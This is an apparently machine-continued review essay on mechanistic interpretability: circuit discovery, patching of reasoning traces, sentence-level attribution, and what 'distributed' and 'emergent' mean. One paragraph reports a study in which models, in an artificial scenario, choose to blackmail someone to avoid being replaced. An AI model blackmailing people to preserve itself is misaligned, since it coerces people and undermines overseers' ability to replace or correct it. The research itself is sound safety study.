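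They studied five models from the open Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and extracted three circuits per condition, 75 in all. To find the circuits they used ACDC, a method from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. ACDC works backwards from the output and deletes each connection whose removal changes the output by less than a set threshold.

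Circuits differed both between bands and within the same band. To test whether the differences mattered, Makou and colleagues started with the connections found in all five conditions and added those found only for one band. If the added connections were specialised, they should have helped mainly on that band. The last column of the table gives the improvement on the other bands as a share of the improvement on that band's own prompts.

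| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy kept by connections found in all five conditions | Help to other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 80% | 76% | 71% | 81% |
| 160M | 59% | 56% | 67% | 93% |
| 410M | 45% | 43% | 53% | 96% |
| 1B | 48% | 47% | 45% | 94% |
| 1.4B | 39% | 37% | 14% | 97% |

The supposedly specialised connections helped everywhere. The strict core, which contains only connections found in all five conditions, did poorly in the largest model, but connections found in at least three of the five recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70M parameters. The strict core probably did poorly because the search selects one of several interchangeable routes each time, so few connections turn up in all five conditions.

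Makou and colleagues also swapped the internal state at the final position between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped-in state at least 94% of the time, about as often as with swaps within a band. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement gave similar results for the circuits but did not repeat the swaps.

A test that never finds specialisation might be too weak to detect it. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on the first token, the network had to copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and recall a memorised answer. In six networks, direct ablations confirmed that copying relied on attention and recall on MLPs. The same analysis found a clear difference between the rules. Their circuits overlapped by 21%, compared with 79% for repeated searches on one rule, and the connections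 specific to one rule did not help with the other.

This control makes the result on word frequency much more convincing, although it shows only that the method can detect a large, deliberately built difference. Each connection in a circuit is either on or off for the whole prompt, so the method could miss a difference between bands that use the same connection at different positions.

Chen and colleagues interpret the variety among circuits as many competing mechanisms, while Makou and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with the first, interpret similar variety as many descriptions of one mechanism. The second interpretation has better support for the copying task because it is based on tests of what the circuits do. Chen and colleagues mainly compare accuracy and connections, so their IOI circuits might share a method or use several. Running those circuits on unfamiliar prompts, such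 as ones that repeat the other name, would help to settle this, because circuits that fail on different prompts cannot be descriptions of a single mechanism.

Makou and colleagues also acknowledge the limits of their evidence. It directly supports the claims that the search is unstable and that several adequate circuits exist. It is consistent with a network that has several independent routes to the answer, but they would need targeted ablations of several circuits to demonstrate that.

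### Did the search find the circuit or build it?

Both readings assume that the circuits were in the network before the search began. But learning a mask is a kind of training, with examples, a loss and gradients, so it might assemble a solution from parts that the network never uses that way, especially when everything outside the circuit is set to zero.

This can happen even in networks that have learned nothing. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) describes masks that brought untrained image classifiers to 65.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a ten-category test where guessing scores 10%. Those masks switched individual weights on and off, which gives a search far more freedom than choosing among 32,500 connections. The natural control is to run the same search on an untrained copy of the model. As *Break It Down* (2023) points out, if the search did equally well on that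 copy, the circuits would reveal nothing about what the model has learned. Chen and colleagues report no such control, so it is unclear how much of their circuits' accuracy comes from GPT-2 and how much from the mask.

*weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) reports the closest test on trained language models. It examines a pruning method introduced in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao et al., 2025) for small models with most of their weights set to zero. Drori used the method to search for a circuit that follows a nonsensical rule: continue a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found one with about 30 nodes and over 95% accuracy, although the model had no reason to have learned the rule. A circuit for choosing "he" or "she" needed only about 10 nodes, so a very small circuit is still some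 evidence of a real mechanism.

Circuits for real tasks also departed from the model. In one, a head that normally attends to the name attended equally to every token, as L10H7 does in the three-connection IOI circuit. Drori ran 100 searches on a simplified IOI task, using only prompts with two people of different genders. Many of the circuits that succeeded on these prompts failed almost completely when the genders matched, though the full model was still right 81% of the time. These circuits probably relied on a shortcut, such as choosing the opposite gender from the second name.

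Zero ablation is part of the problem. It usually gave Drori smaller circuits than mean ablation, which needed about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. A reply to Drori's post suggests this is because a search in a large network can choose deletions whose effects cancel out in the way required. The reply recommends ablating random or deliberately awkward subsets of the remaining parts, so that a circuit can't rely on one convenient combination.

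The objection applies less to Makou and colleagues' circuits. ACDC fills the removed connections with activations from another prompt, compares the circuit with the model's full output distribution, and does not train a mask. But these circuits also depend on the type of ablation. When activations outside the circuit were set to zero, the circuits from the larger models lost nearly all their accuracy.

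Tools that replace parts of a model raise a similar concern about multi-step reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues built substitutes of this kind, called cross-layer transcoders, for Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a toy model with a known circuit, that they can turn a multi-hop chain into a sum of single-hop circuits with the same behaviour. The direct path from Dallas to Austin in the graph for Haiku could be partly such an artefact. Swapping Texas for California avoids this weakness because the swap took place in Haiku itself.

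### What is left of "located"

If changing some components changes the answer, those components mediate the behaviour, even if other circuits can also produce it. A circuit can also still be sufficient for the behaviour, but only relative to a set of prompts and a type of ablation. A circuit found with a learned mask may show what the network's parts can be made to do rather than what they normally do.

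Removing any of the 75 copying circuits left the model with at most 0.44% accuracy. Each circuit as a whole was therefore necessary, even though the circuits had very different sets of connections, so necessity can't be used to choose between them. The circuit for copying is not unique, at least in its connections.

Describing a network at a different level of detail does not readily yield circuits that are both consistent across a task's prompts and specific to that task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared circuits across six tasks and five models. With the more established of its two search methods, components that recurred in at least half of a task's prompts made up about 89% of a typical prompt's circuit. But ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than ablating the circuit for a different task. Circuits of individual neurons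 were much more specific to their task, but the recurring neurons made up only about 4% of a typical prompt's circuit.

The search method affected the resulting circuit more than the task did. Circuits that the two methods found for the same task overlapped by 23%, while circuits that one of the methods found for different tasks overlapped by 56%.

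## Reasoning written out over many tokens

When a model writes out its reasoning, the computation runs over many forward passes, often thousands on a hard maths problem. A causal account of the answer therefore has to cover the whole *trace*, meaning the text the model writes before its answer and the passes that produce that text.

### Text as memory

Suppose a model answers the question about the official language by first writing "The Colosseum is in Italy." The pass that produces "Italy" completes the first hop. The next pass takes "Italy" as input, so the second hop starts from the first layer and can use the same copy of the fact about Italy's official language that the model would use if asked directly.

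In later passes, attention heads also read activations at earlier positions. But the weights are fixed, so the tokens written so far fully determine those activations. Apart from values that the model could recompute from the text, each pass adds only one token for later passes to use. Pan and colleagues describe *iteration heads*, which carry interim results forward by attending to what the model has just written, such as "Step 4" when it is about to write "Step 5".

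A model can also write a step and then ignore it. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) proposes a test in which the model answers the same question with no trace, its own trace, a correct trace, a slightly corrupted one, or an irrelevant one of the same length. If corrupting one number in the trace changes the answer, the model was using that number.

Models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so one prompt can lead to many different traces. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, separate three causal questions that researchers can ask about them:

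- How does the internal representation of one step affect that of a later step?
- How does a step change the range of traces and answers that the model might go on to produce?
- In one particular trace, how much do the later steps depend on an earlier one?

Patching addresses the first question, and interventions on the text address the other two.

### Why one patch no longer isolates a step

A researcher might patch a head just before the model writes "Italy", using the head's value from a run about the Louvre. If the patch is strong enough, the model writes "France" and continues from there, so the final answer changes to French. This change doesn't show which components carried out the second hop. If the patch is slightly too weak, the model still writes "Italy", and the effect on the answer largely disappears. Patching the same head a few tokens later may also do nothing, because the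 country is already in the text. Once two runs have produced texts of different lengths, there is no longer a matching position to take a value from.

Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, tried to get around this by patching from many positions into one. They gave Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, 32 arithmetic word problems. In the clean run the model wrote out its reasoning, and in the corrupted run it answered immediately. They took each attention head's output at every token of the reasoning and inserted it into the corrupted run just after "The answer is".

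No single head moved the output meaningfully towards the clean run, but a set combining up to three heads for each part of speech in the trace did. Zeroing the selected heads while the model reasoned cut its accuracy from 65.6% to 0%, compared with 37.5% for randomly chosen heads.

Another control narrows the gap. Dura and colleagues also removed the heads that responded most strongly to random activations, and accuracy fell to 12.5%, or four of 32 problems. Much of the damage may therefore come from removing heads that are sensitive to any disturbance. The patching also targets only the answer, so it can show that activations from the trace help the model to answer, but not how one written step leads to the next.

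### Deductive traces, cut into decisions

Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, obtained much clearer results by studying the trace one token at a time. Their puzzles consist of facts, named by letters, and rules for deriving new ones. The model writes a series of inference steps, and in each step it names the facts it uses, the rule it applies and the new fact that follows.

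Researchers first fed correct reasoning traces to four models and recorded the probability each model gave to each token. Most tokens were easy to predict. The uncertain ones mainly determined which premise to use, whether to stop adding premises, or which rule to apply.

For each decision, they built pairs of prompts with the same length and format but a different right choice, for example by swapping the contents of two rules. They then patched heads at the token just before the decision and measured

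share restored = (d(patched) − d(corrupted)) / (d(clean) − d(corrupted))

where d is the logit of the clean prompt's choice minus the logit of the corrupted prompt's choice. This is the denoising effect (PIE) as a share of the total difference between the prompts.

In each of five models, about 3% of the attention heads restored nearly all of the difference for choosing a premise or a rule, and roughly 60–85% of it for deciding when to stop. In Llama 3.1 8B, this was 30 of 1,024 heads, and a single head restored over 30% of the difference for choosing a rule. The sets of heads for different decisions partly overlap. The pattern was the same in three prompt formats, two of them closer to ordinary prose.

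Other parts of the process were harder to locate. The heads that read the facts and rules from the prompt sit in earlier layers, and the top 30 of them usually restored much less. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that several heads read the same information and can replace one another. They also looked for heads that follow the overall search order by switching the worked examples in the prompt between breadth-first and depth-first search. These effects were weaker and varied between models and prompt formats.

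Removing the reading and decision heads for all three decisions, about 3% of the model, reduced the share of correct inference steps to almost zero. Removing random heads from the same layers did far less damage. The models often still produced text in the right format, but the deductions no longer made sense. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by less, but the drop shows that these heads are also used for other tasks. Zero ablation itself may have caused some of the damage.

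The method works because it splits the trace into single-step tasks. Each decision meets all five conditions that made indirect object identification tractable, including a one-token answer and a single forward pass. The researchers supply the preceding text, so the two runs cannot diverge.

If the text determines everything a later pass can use, then explaining every decision, given the text before it, also explains the whole trace, provided the explanations cover every kind of token and every text the model might write. Nguyen and colleagues explain three kinds of token, and only after correct text. When Qwen3-8B writes its own steps, it gets only about 65% of them right, and the experiments do not show what its heads do after a mistake. Of the roles they tested, only the search order spans many steps, and it was the one they had most trouble locating.

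### An answer that the text has already given away

Many patching experiments measure the final answer, but this can be the wrong thing to measure when a model has written out its reasoning first. In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, Mishra (2026) found this with four small models, of 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, that solved grade-school maths problems. Two were trained on the outputs of a larger reasoning model (distilled), and two were ordinary instruction-tuned models that also reason step by step.

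Mishra scored each attention head by how much ablating it raised the model's *loss* on a chosen set of tokens. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct token. With the reasoning in context, the loss on the answer tokens was between 0.00009 and 0.0036, which means a probability above 99.6%. Without the reasoning, the loss rose by 1.2 to 1.7. The model usually states the answer in its reasoning, so at the end it only has to copy that answer. Ablating a head that helped work out the answer therefore has almost no effect on the copying.

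To see whether this matters in practice, Mishra removed the 40 or so lowest-scoring heads from each 1.5-billion-parameter model. Accuracy was 28 percentage points lower in one model and 32 in the other when the scores came from answer tokens than when they came from reasoning tokens. The results for the larger models were too noisy to settle the question.

Scores from answer tokens with the reasoning deleted gave equally poor results. The heads that matter most when these models answer immediately are evidently a poor guide to the heads they need to write out a solution. Finding a circuit for latent reasoning may therefore do little to explain how the same model reasons in text.

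### Neurons too small to measure

Mishra also tested how finely one can divide the network, by ablating MLP neurons and measuring the change in loss on reasoning tokens. Ablating one of the smaller distilled model's 250,880 neurons changed the loss by a median of 0.000024, well below the 0.0001 that numerical rounding alone could produce. Rankings of single neurons from two halves of the data were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.06. The correlation rose to 0.37 for groups of 30 neurons and 0.78 for groups of 100.

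The effects of single neurons also did not add up to the effect of ablating them together. Ablating a whole group of 100 neurons raised the loss in 45 of 50 groups, yet the neurons' separate effects summed to a decrease in all 50. Mishra concludes that the effects of individual neurons cancel. Interactions like those found among attention heads could explain the mismatch, but so could a small measurement error. Each reading is below the measurement floor, and adding a hundred of them also adds up any bias they share, which would explain why every sum was negative. Mishra's gradient-based estimates for single neurons also failed a check against real ablations. There is good evidence that the effects of single neurons cannot be measured this way, but weaker evidence that they cancel.

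Ablating a larger set of neurons, the top-scoring 1%, raised the loss by 0.70, while ablating random sets raised it by less than 0.09. But these neurons were not specific to reasoning. When Mishra subtracted each neuron's importance on text without reasoning from its score and ablated the top 1% by the new score, the loss rose by only 0.42. The "reasoning-specific" ranking of attention heads differed from the general ranking about as much as two versions of it computed on different data differed from each other.

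The results in *CircuitLens* (Chen, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) only appear to contradict this, because they do not show that the selected heads are specific to reasoning. The researchers ablated each of the 784 heads in a 7-billion-parameter maths model and compared the damage on olympiad problems with the damage on trivial arithmetic. Three repetitions with different problems selected nearly the same heads, 46 of which the researchers kept. However, their score subtracts only half of the damage on trivial problems, so a head that matters equally for both can still rank highly. The two kinds of damage were also correlated at about 0.75. The researchers do not claim to have found a causal pathway.

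The results on deductive traces are also compatible with Mishra's, because the studies differ in the size of the parts they tested and in what they measured. A head in these models writes 128 numbers to the residual stream through its own set of weights, while a neuron is one of thousands in its layer. Mishra places the limit of measurement somewhere between the two. Nguyen and colleagues measured a choice between two specified tokens at the moment of decision, on prompts that differed only in what determined that choice. Mishra averaged the loss over all the tokens in a solution, most of which may have nothing to do with a given neuron. A neuron could therefore matter a great deal for one decision and barely change this average.

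Both studies also found that the important parts are not exclusive to reasoning. Mishra's results on neurons and specificity come from one model family and one kind of maths problem, so the threshold of 100 neurons may well differ for other models or problems. Measuring neurons with Nguyen and colleagues' matched prompts would show how much of the limit comes from the neurons and how much from the averaging.

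### Heads that appear with reasoning training

Training a model to reason might create components specialised for reasoning. *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) compared circuits before and after such training and counted an attention head as *emergent* if it appeared only in the circuit after training. When a model learned from written solutions, emergent heads accumulated and mostly stayed. Under GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, they appeared and disappeared as the reward fluctuated, and few remained at the end.

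The researchers set between five and ten heads to zero at a time in two distilled models to test whether the new heads matter. The table gives the percentage of problems the models solved in two maths competitions.

| Heads removed | 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 1.5B, AMC | 7B, AIME 2024 | 7B, AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 66.2 | 40.0 | 81.9 |
| Emergent heads | 26.6 | 59.0 | 53.3 | 78.3 |
| Heads found only before training | 30.0 | 53.0 | 53.3 | 83.1 |
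| Heads from a trivia circuit | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 79.5 |

This is weak evidence for reasoning heads. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the drop from 30.0% to 26.6% amounts to one problem, and the larger model did better without its emergent heads. In the smaller model, heads from a trivia task mattered far more than the emergent heads. However, removing about ten emergent heads from another model, trained on written solutions, brought its scores close to zero.

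Park and colleagues' method for finding the circuits may be part of the problem. Their prompt pairs contrasted the opening words of a reasoning model, such as "Okay, so I have this problem", with those of the original model. Some of the emergent heads may therefore control the style of the opening rather than the reasoning that follows.

They also examined Qwen3-8B, which lets users switch reasoning on or off, and found no heads that were active only with reasoning on. The switch is easier to locate. In some models, an empty reasoning block in the prompt turns reasoning off. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) found that about 90% of heads give this block less than 1% of their attention, while five to seven heads in each model give it at least 10%. Preventing all heads from attending to the block had almost the same effect as deleting it. So a few heads may carry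 the signal for whether to reason, even if the reasoning is spread much more widely.

Researchers who look for whole regions of the network don't fully agree on where reasoning happens. In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tracked how pairs of heads vary together as a model writes. The heads that seemed to combine information were concentrated in the middle layers, and removing them did more harm than removing random heads. In *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) skipped one layer at a time in models that also process images, and found that maths performance fell most when the skipped layer was in the last third. The models and methods differ, so both results could be right. In the second study, freezing the middle or late layers during reinforcement learning removed most of the improvement. This shows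 which layers training has to change, but the finished model may do its reasoning in other layers.

### Intervening on whole sentences

Researchers can also intervene on the text rather than the network. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) argue that a single forward pass is too small a unit for studying reasoning models, and use sentences instead. They analysed 20 solutions to hard maths problems, written by a 14-billion-parameter model and averaging 144 sentences each.

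To measure a sentence's importance, they deleted it and everything after it, then let the model continue 100 times. They kept the continuations in which the new sentence meant something different, and compared the final answers with those from 100 continuations that kept the original sentence:

importance(S) = KL divergence between p(answer | S replaced) and p(answer | S kept)

Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step scored higher than sentences that carried out a calculation. An older method, which stops the model after each sentence and makes it answer, gave the opposite ranking.

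In one of their examples, the model is asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It starts towards the wrong answer, 20, but in sentence 13 it decides to convert the number to decimal first, and from there it usually reaches the right answer, 19. This plan largely determines the answer, but interrupting the model at sentence 13 doesn't reveal that, because the model doesn't do the calculation until much later.

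The same distinction affects claims about when a model has reached its answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, measured the probability of the answer after each step. It often jumped to a high value in a single step, well before the reasoning ended, and stayed there. Ending the reasoning at that point shortened it by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy. This method finds the step at which the answer becomes available, but an earlier plan may already have made that step likely.

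A model can also restate a deleted sentence later in its reasoning, much as a backup head takes over when researchers ablate another head. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resampled repeatedly until a sentence's content stayed out of the rest of the trace. In an artificial scenario where models can blackmail someone to avoid being replaced, sentences about the model's own survival disappeared after one to four attempts. They had almost no effect on whether the model chose blackmail, while sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

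These estimates have a weakness, because the researchers keep only continuations in which the content never returns. A continuation may not mention a plan because something else has already made the model less likely to choose blackmail, and the measured effect would then include the influence of that other factor.

Macar and colleagues also compared handwritten sentences with sentences of similar meaning that the model produced at the same point. The handwritten sentences had little effect on the final decision, while some of the model's own sentences eliminated blackmail. A handwritten edit that changes nothing is therefore poor evidence that a step doesn't matter, since the edit may have had no effect because the model would not have written it.

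Their closest analogue to activation patching transplants part of a trace. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer and selected 40 traces that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then placed the first few sentences of each trace after the same question without the hint, let the model continue, and repeated this with progressively longer excerpts. The hinted answer usually became more common gradually, without jumping at any one sentence. The hint's influence was spread out even at the level of sentences, so it would have been a mistake to look for a single decisive step.

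Resampling is expensive. Wei and colleagues use a cheaper method that keeps the trace fixed, removes one sentence at a time and measures how much less likely each later sentence becomes. They fit a linear model to the results:

log-probability of sentence t = constant + Σ (weight of sentence s × 1 if s is present, 0 if not)

The sum runs over the question and all earlier sentences. On one set of maths problems, the weights predicted the models' behaviour up to 15–30% better than a method from *Thought Anchors* that blocks attention to a sentence. But the linear model assumes the effects of sentences add together. If a trace states the same result twice, removing either one may change little, and both get a low weight even though the model needs one of them.

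Finding an important sentence in the text doesn't show which of the model's components act on it. Bogdan and colleagues looked for these components by identifying *receiver heads*, attention heads that focus on a few earlier sentences, often plans and checks. On a separate set of problems, the intact model solved 64%. Removing 128 of its 1,920 heads made no significant difference, whether or not they were receiver heads. Removing 512 reduced accuracy to 28% when they were receiver heads and 37% when they were other heads, mostly chosen at random from the same layers. Receiver heads seem to matter more than others, but the difference became clear only after over a quarter of the model's heads were removed.

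## Distributed and emergent behaviour: what the terms claim

Results like the one for receiver heads lead people to call reasoning "distributed" or "emergent", and they often use the two words interchangeably with each other or with "redundant" and "interactive". The four words describe different properties, and each property requires different evidence.

### Five claims about a behaviour

| Claim | Meaning | Simple case |
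|---|---|---|
| Distributed | Many components each carry a small share of the effect | 100 neurons each add 0.04 to a logit difference of 4 |
| Redundant | More than one component can supply the same thing | The OR network, which survives the loss of either part |
| Interactive | The joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects | The AND network, which fails as badly without one part as without both |
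| Weakly emergent | The whole has a property that no part has, and it follows from the parts and their connections | Two heads that together continue a repeated sequence |
| Strongly emergent | The whole has a property that would not follow even from complete knowledge of the parts and their connections | An imaginary network that answers "Rome" although its own arithmetic gives "Paris" |

The hundred neurons are distributed but neither redundant nor interactive. Ablating one removes 1% of the effect and ablating fifty removes half, so their effects add and none compensates for the loss of another. The OR network is redundant, even though it has only two parts. It is also interactive, because redundancy is one way that effects can fail to add.

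Whether a behaviour is distributed depends on how the researcher divides the network. Suppose a behaviour depends on a hundred neurons that always fire in the same proportions. Their combined output then lies along a single direction in the residual stream, and a researcher who treats that direction as one component will find that it accounts for the whole effect.

The two heads in the table form a mechanism that Elhage and colleagues worked out in two-layer networks. At each position, a head in the first layer records the previous token. A head in the second layer attends to a position where the recorded token matches the current one, and copies the token at that position. If a text mentions Ada Lovelace and later says "Ada" again, the pair predicts "Lovelace". Neither head can do this alone, but the behaviour can be located precisely in the pair, so a behaviour can be both weakly emergent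 and localised.

Strong emergence is a much bolder claim. *Emergence logical functional and dynamical* describes the classical view that scientists can observe some higher-level properties but never infer them from the laws governing the parts. The philosophers Mill and Broad thought that chemical compounds and living organisms had such properties. Quantum mechanics later explained chemical bonding, and the biochemistry of DNA explained inheritance. Philosophers who still defend strong emergence mostly apply it to conscious experience. A language model's behaviour is not a promising candidate, because anyone with the weights, the prompt and the random numbers used for sampling can compute every token it will produce.

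It is possible to compute an output without understanding it. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, called a system complex if it has many parts that interact in a way that isn't simple. The whole is then more than the sum of its parts only in the practical sense that its properties are hard to infer from the parts and their laws. Simon concluded that "an in-principle reductionist may be at the same time a pragmatic holist".

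### Interactions, and abilities that appear suddenly

Whether two heads interact can depend on the units used to measure their effects. Suppose a model is choosing between two answers, and two heads each add 2 to the logit difference in favour of the right one, starting from 0. Their effects add exactly in logits, but not in probabilities. The probability of the right answer rises from 50% to 88% with one head and to 98% with both, so each head alone adds 38 points but the two together add only 48. The network is the same in both cases. An interaction between two heads is therefore weak evidence that the whole has a property its parts lack.

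In writing on language models, "emergent" often has another meaning. It describes an ability that small models lack and larger ones have, which can arise with no change in how the parts work together. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, the model must get all of them right, and errors are independent. Gradual improvement on each step can then make the task seem to become possible all at once. If accuracy on each step rises from 80% to 95% and then 99% as models get larger, success on the whole task rises from 1% to 36% and then 82%.

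A sudden improvement can also reflect a new mechanism. The small networks that learned to combine facts after long training did so by developing a structure in which upper layers used the bridge entity. Researchers found this structure by looking inside the networks, and could not have inferred it from the accuracy curve alone.

### Synergy

Information theory offers another way to ask whether parts do something together that they don't do separately. The *mutual information* between a part and the output is the amount, in bits, by which knowing the part's value reduces uncertainty about the output. For two parts A and B and an output Y, a simple measure is

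net synergy = I(A and B; Y) − I(A; Y) − I(B; Y)

It is positive if the pair carries more information than its members do separately, and negative if its members mostly carry the same information. The table compares it with INT, the interaction term used earlier, for toy networks whose parts are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. For the information measures, each part is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the two parts vary independently in the first four rows.

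| Output | INT | Bits from A | Bits from B | Bits from both | Net synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B | +1 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.81 | +0.19 |
| A OR B | −1 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.81 | +0.19 |
| A XOR B | −2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| A + B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | +0.5 |
| A OR B, with B always equal to A | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Net synergy gives AND and OR the same score, although one network needs both parts and the other needs only one. It is also positive for plain addition, where nothing interacts. Correlating the OR network's inputs changes its score from positive to negative without any change to the network. In XOR, the measure detects a relationship that single-part statistics miss, because neither part alone gives any information about the output. But it describes activity on a chosen set of inputs, so it can't replace an intervention.

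Language model researchers have not settled on one meaning of the word. Jain and colleagues define it by joint ablation, whereas Zhang, Shen and colleagues use statistics on pairs of heads, which is closer to the measure in the table. Their ablations are better evidence that the heads matter than the statistics alone, but don't show that the heads matter *because* they combine information.

### When a system divides into parts

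Simon also gave a condition under which a complex system can be understood through its parts. In his example, a building has perfectly insulated outer walls. The walls between its rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, the cubicles within each room even out in hours, while the rooms take days to reach the same temperature.

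A matrix can list the rate at which heat flows between each pair of cubicles, per degree of temperature difference. If cubicles in the same room are next to each other in the matrix, the large numbers form blocks along the diagonal, and every number outside the blocks is below some small value ε. Simon called a system like this *nearly decomposable*. Each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in aggregate in the long run, so one temperature per room is enough to describe how the rooms affect each other over time.

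Suppose a building has two rooms with two cubicles each. Heat flows at a rate of 1 between cubicles in the same room and 0.01 between the two cubicles that share the wall separating the rooms. Temperature differences within a room then shrink about 200 times as fast as the difference between the rooms. A researcher who doesn't know where the walls are might group one cubicle from the first room with one from the second. The researcher would then find strong interactions between the groups and almost none inside them, and might conclude that the building has no separable parts.

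The same mistake is possible with a transformer. Later components can read anything that earlier ones have written to the residual stream, so the architecture doesn't isolate components from one another. Training determines which connections are strong. Whether the trained network is nearly decomposable is an empirical question, and it could be nearly decomposable into some other set of parts even if it isn't into heads.

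Simon thought that such systems were more likely to arise in nature, and illustrated why with two watchmakers who make watches of 1,000 parts. One builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, while the other has to start again after every interruption. If there is a 1% chance of an interruption as each part is added, the second takes about 4,000 times as long to finish a watch. This is a weak reason to expect the same structure in a trained network, because training adjusts all the weights together rather than assembling finished pieces. Simon also warned that we may largely fail to understand complex systems without a hierarchy. If so, the systems that scientists have explained are a biased sample, much like the tasks on which localisation has succeeded.

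Written-out reasoning fits part of Simon's picture. A lot happens within each forward pass, but later passes can be computed from the text alone. The text is a narrow link between passes, but its effect can be large, since one token can change everything that follows.

### How biologists look for parts

*Discovering complexity* (Bechtel and Richardson, 1993) describes two strategies biologists use to find mechanisms. As *Dynamics and Decomposition* (Bechtel, 1997) summarises them, decomposition identifies the component tasks a system must perform, and localisation identifies the components that perform them.

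Research often starts with direct localisation, which assigns a whole activity to one component. In 1861, Broca attributed articulate speech to an area of the frontal cortex. Wernicke later divided language into several tasks and assigned them to different areas, an example of complex localisation. Complex localisation still assumes that information moves in one direction from part to part. When researchers find feedback, they move to a model of an *integrated system*, whose components regulate one another. The components need only be independent enough for a researcher to say what each one does.

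Bechtel used this last possibility to answer theorists who thought that the brain's dense connections ruled out decomposition. A model of the macaque visual system has 32 regions and roughly 300 connections, about a third of those possible, yet researchers think that different regions process colour, shape and movement. The critics had considered only a fully connected whole and completely isolated modules. Bechtel does accept one of their points, that two tasks may share a pathway even if one injury impairs only the first and another impairs only the second, because a single artificial network can produce the same pattern.

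Bechtel also warned against assuming that a system divides its work the way a person would. A centrifugal governor, for example, keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. As the engine speeds up, two spinning arms swing outwards and close the steam valve. The arms, linkage and valve do different jobs, but none of those jobs matches a step in a program that measures the speed and calculates a correction.

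The hops of a question are also a person's description of the task. "Find the state, then find its capital" comes from the wording of the Dallas question. The swap experiments support that division in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but it may not hold for other models or longer chains. If researchers can't find a component for each hop, the model could have no separable parts, or they could have divided the task into the wrong steps.

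### The argument for a holistic theory

The difficulties described so far suggest an argument:

1. Multi-step behaviour depends on interactions among many parts.
2. Causal methods credit parts one at a time or a few at a time.
3. These methods therefore miss what produces the behaviour.
4. So only a theory of the whole can explain it.

The steps in a chain of reasoning depend on each other, but that doesn't mean many parts of the network are involved. Only two heads work together to continue a repeated sequence. Nguyen and colleagues used about 3% of a model's heads to restore most of the difference between two choices in a deduction. In other cases, such as receiver heads, the evidence points to much wider involvement. Interactions between parts also occur outside multi-step tasks, and the best-measured ones come from indirect object identification. The opening premise is therefore true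 of some behaviours, and researchers have to establish it case by case.

Researchers often credit parts one at a time, but faithfulness tests, Gong and colleagues' joint ablations and Anthropic's pattern swaps all intervene on several parts at once. The second premise therefore describes the simplest experiments better than it describes the whole method.

Even so, effects measured one part at a time can be badly misleading, as the OR network shows. Testing combinations of parts fixes this in principle. With ten parts that can each be clean or corrupted, 1,024 runs give the output for every combination. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small would require 2^144 runs, so in practice researchers can test only a sample.

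A complete table of results would show what happens under every combination but not the rule that connects the results, just as a multiplication table doesn't describe a method for multiplying. Step 3 is correct that even a complete list of effects doesn't explain how the parts work together, but such a list can be evidence for an explanation that does.

The "theory of the whole" in the conclusion could mean either an account of how the parts are organised, from input to output, or an account that gives the parts no separate roles. The premises provide some support for the first reading and almost none for the second, because a model of an integrated system includes both the parts and their interactions.

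In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook defend the first kind of theory. They think safety requires understanding how a system works as a whole, and that researchers can get this understanding by combining decomposition and localisation with *recomposition*, building the system back up from its parts. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Highlighting the label as the cause would not have explained why CLIP relied on it. Researchers found neurons that respond both to images of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict. Kästner and Crook call this kind of understanding holistic, and note that it need not conflict with reductionist methods.

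### What the sceptics add

Some critics think this programme is unlikely to work on large models. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an essay by Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, compares language models with the weather, organisms and minds. Meteorologists don't follow every molecule, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend starting with patterns of activity across many neurons, which researchers can detect and change without knowing which components produce them.

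This is good advice about the level of description, but it doesn't show that the higher level has no parts. Weather forecasters ignore molecules but still calculate how pressure and temperature in one place affect the air next to it. The essay also defines emergent properties as ones that appear at a certain level of complexity, which conflates a system's organisation with its size.

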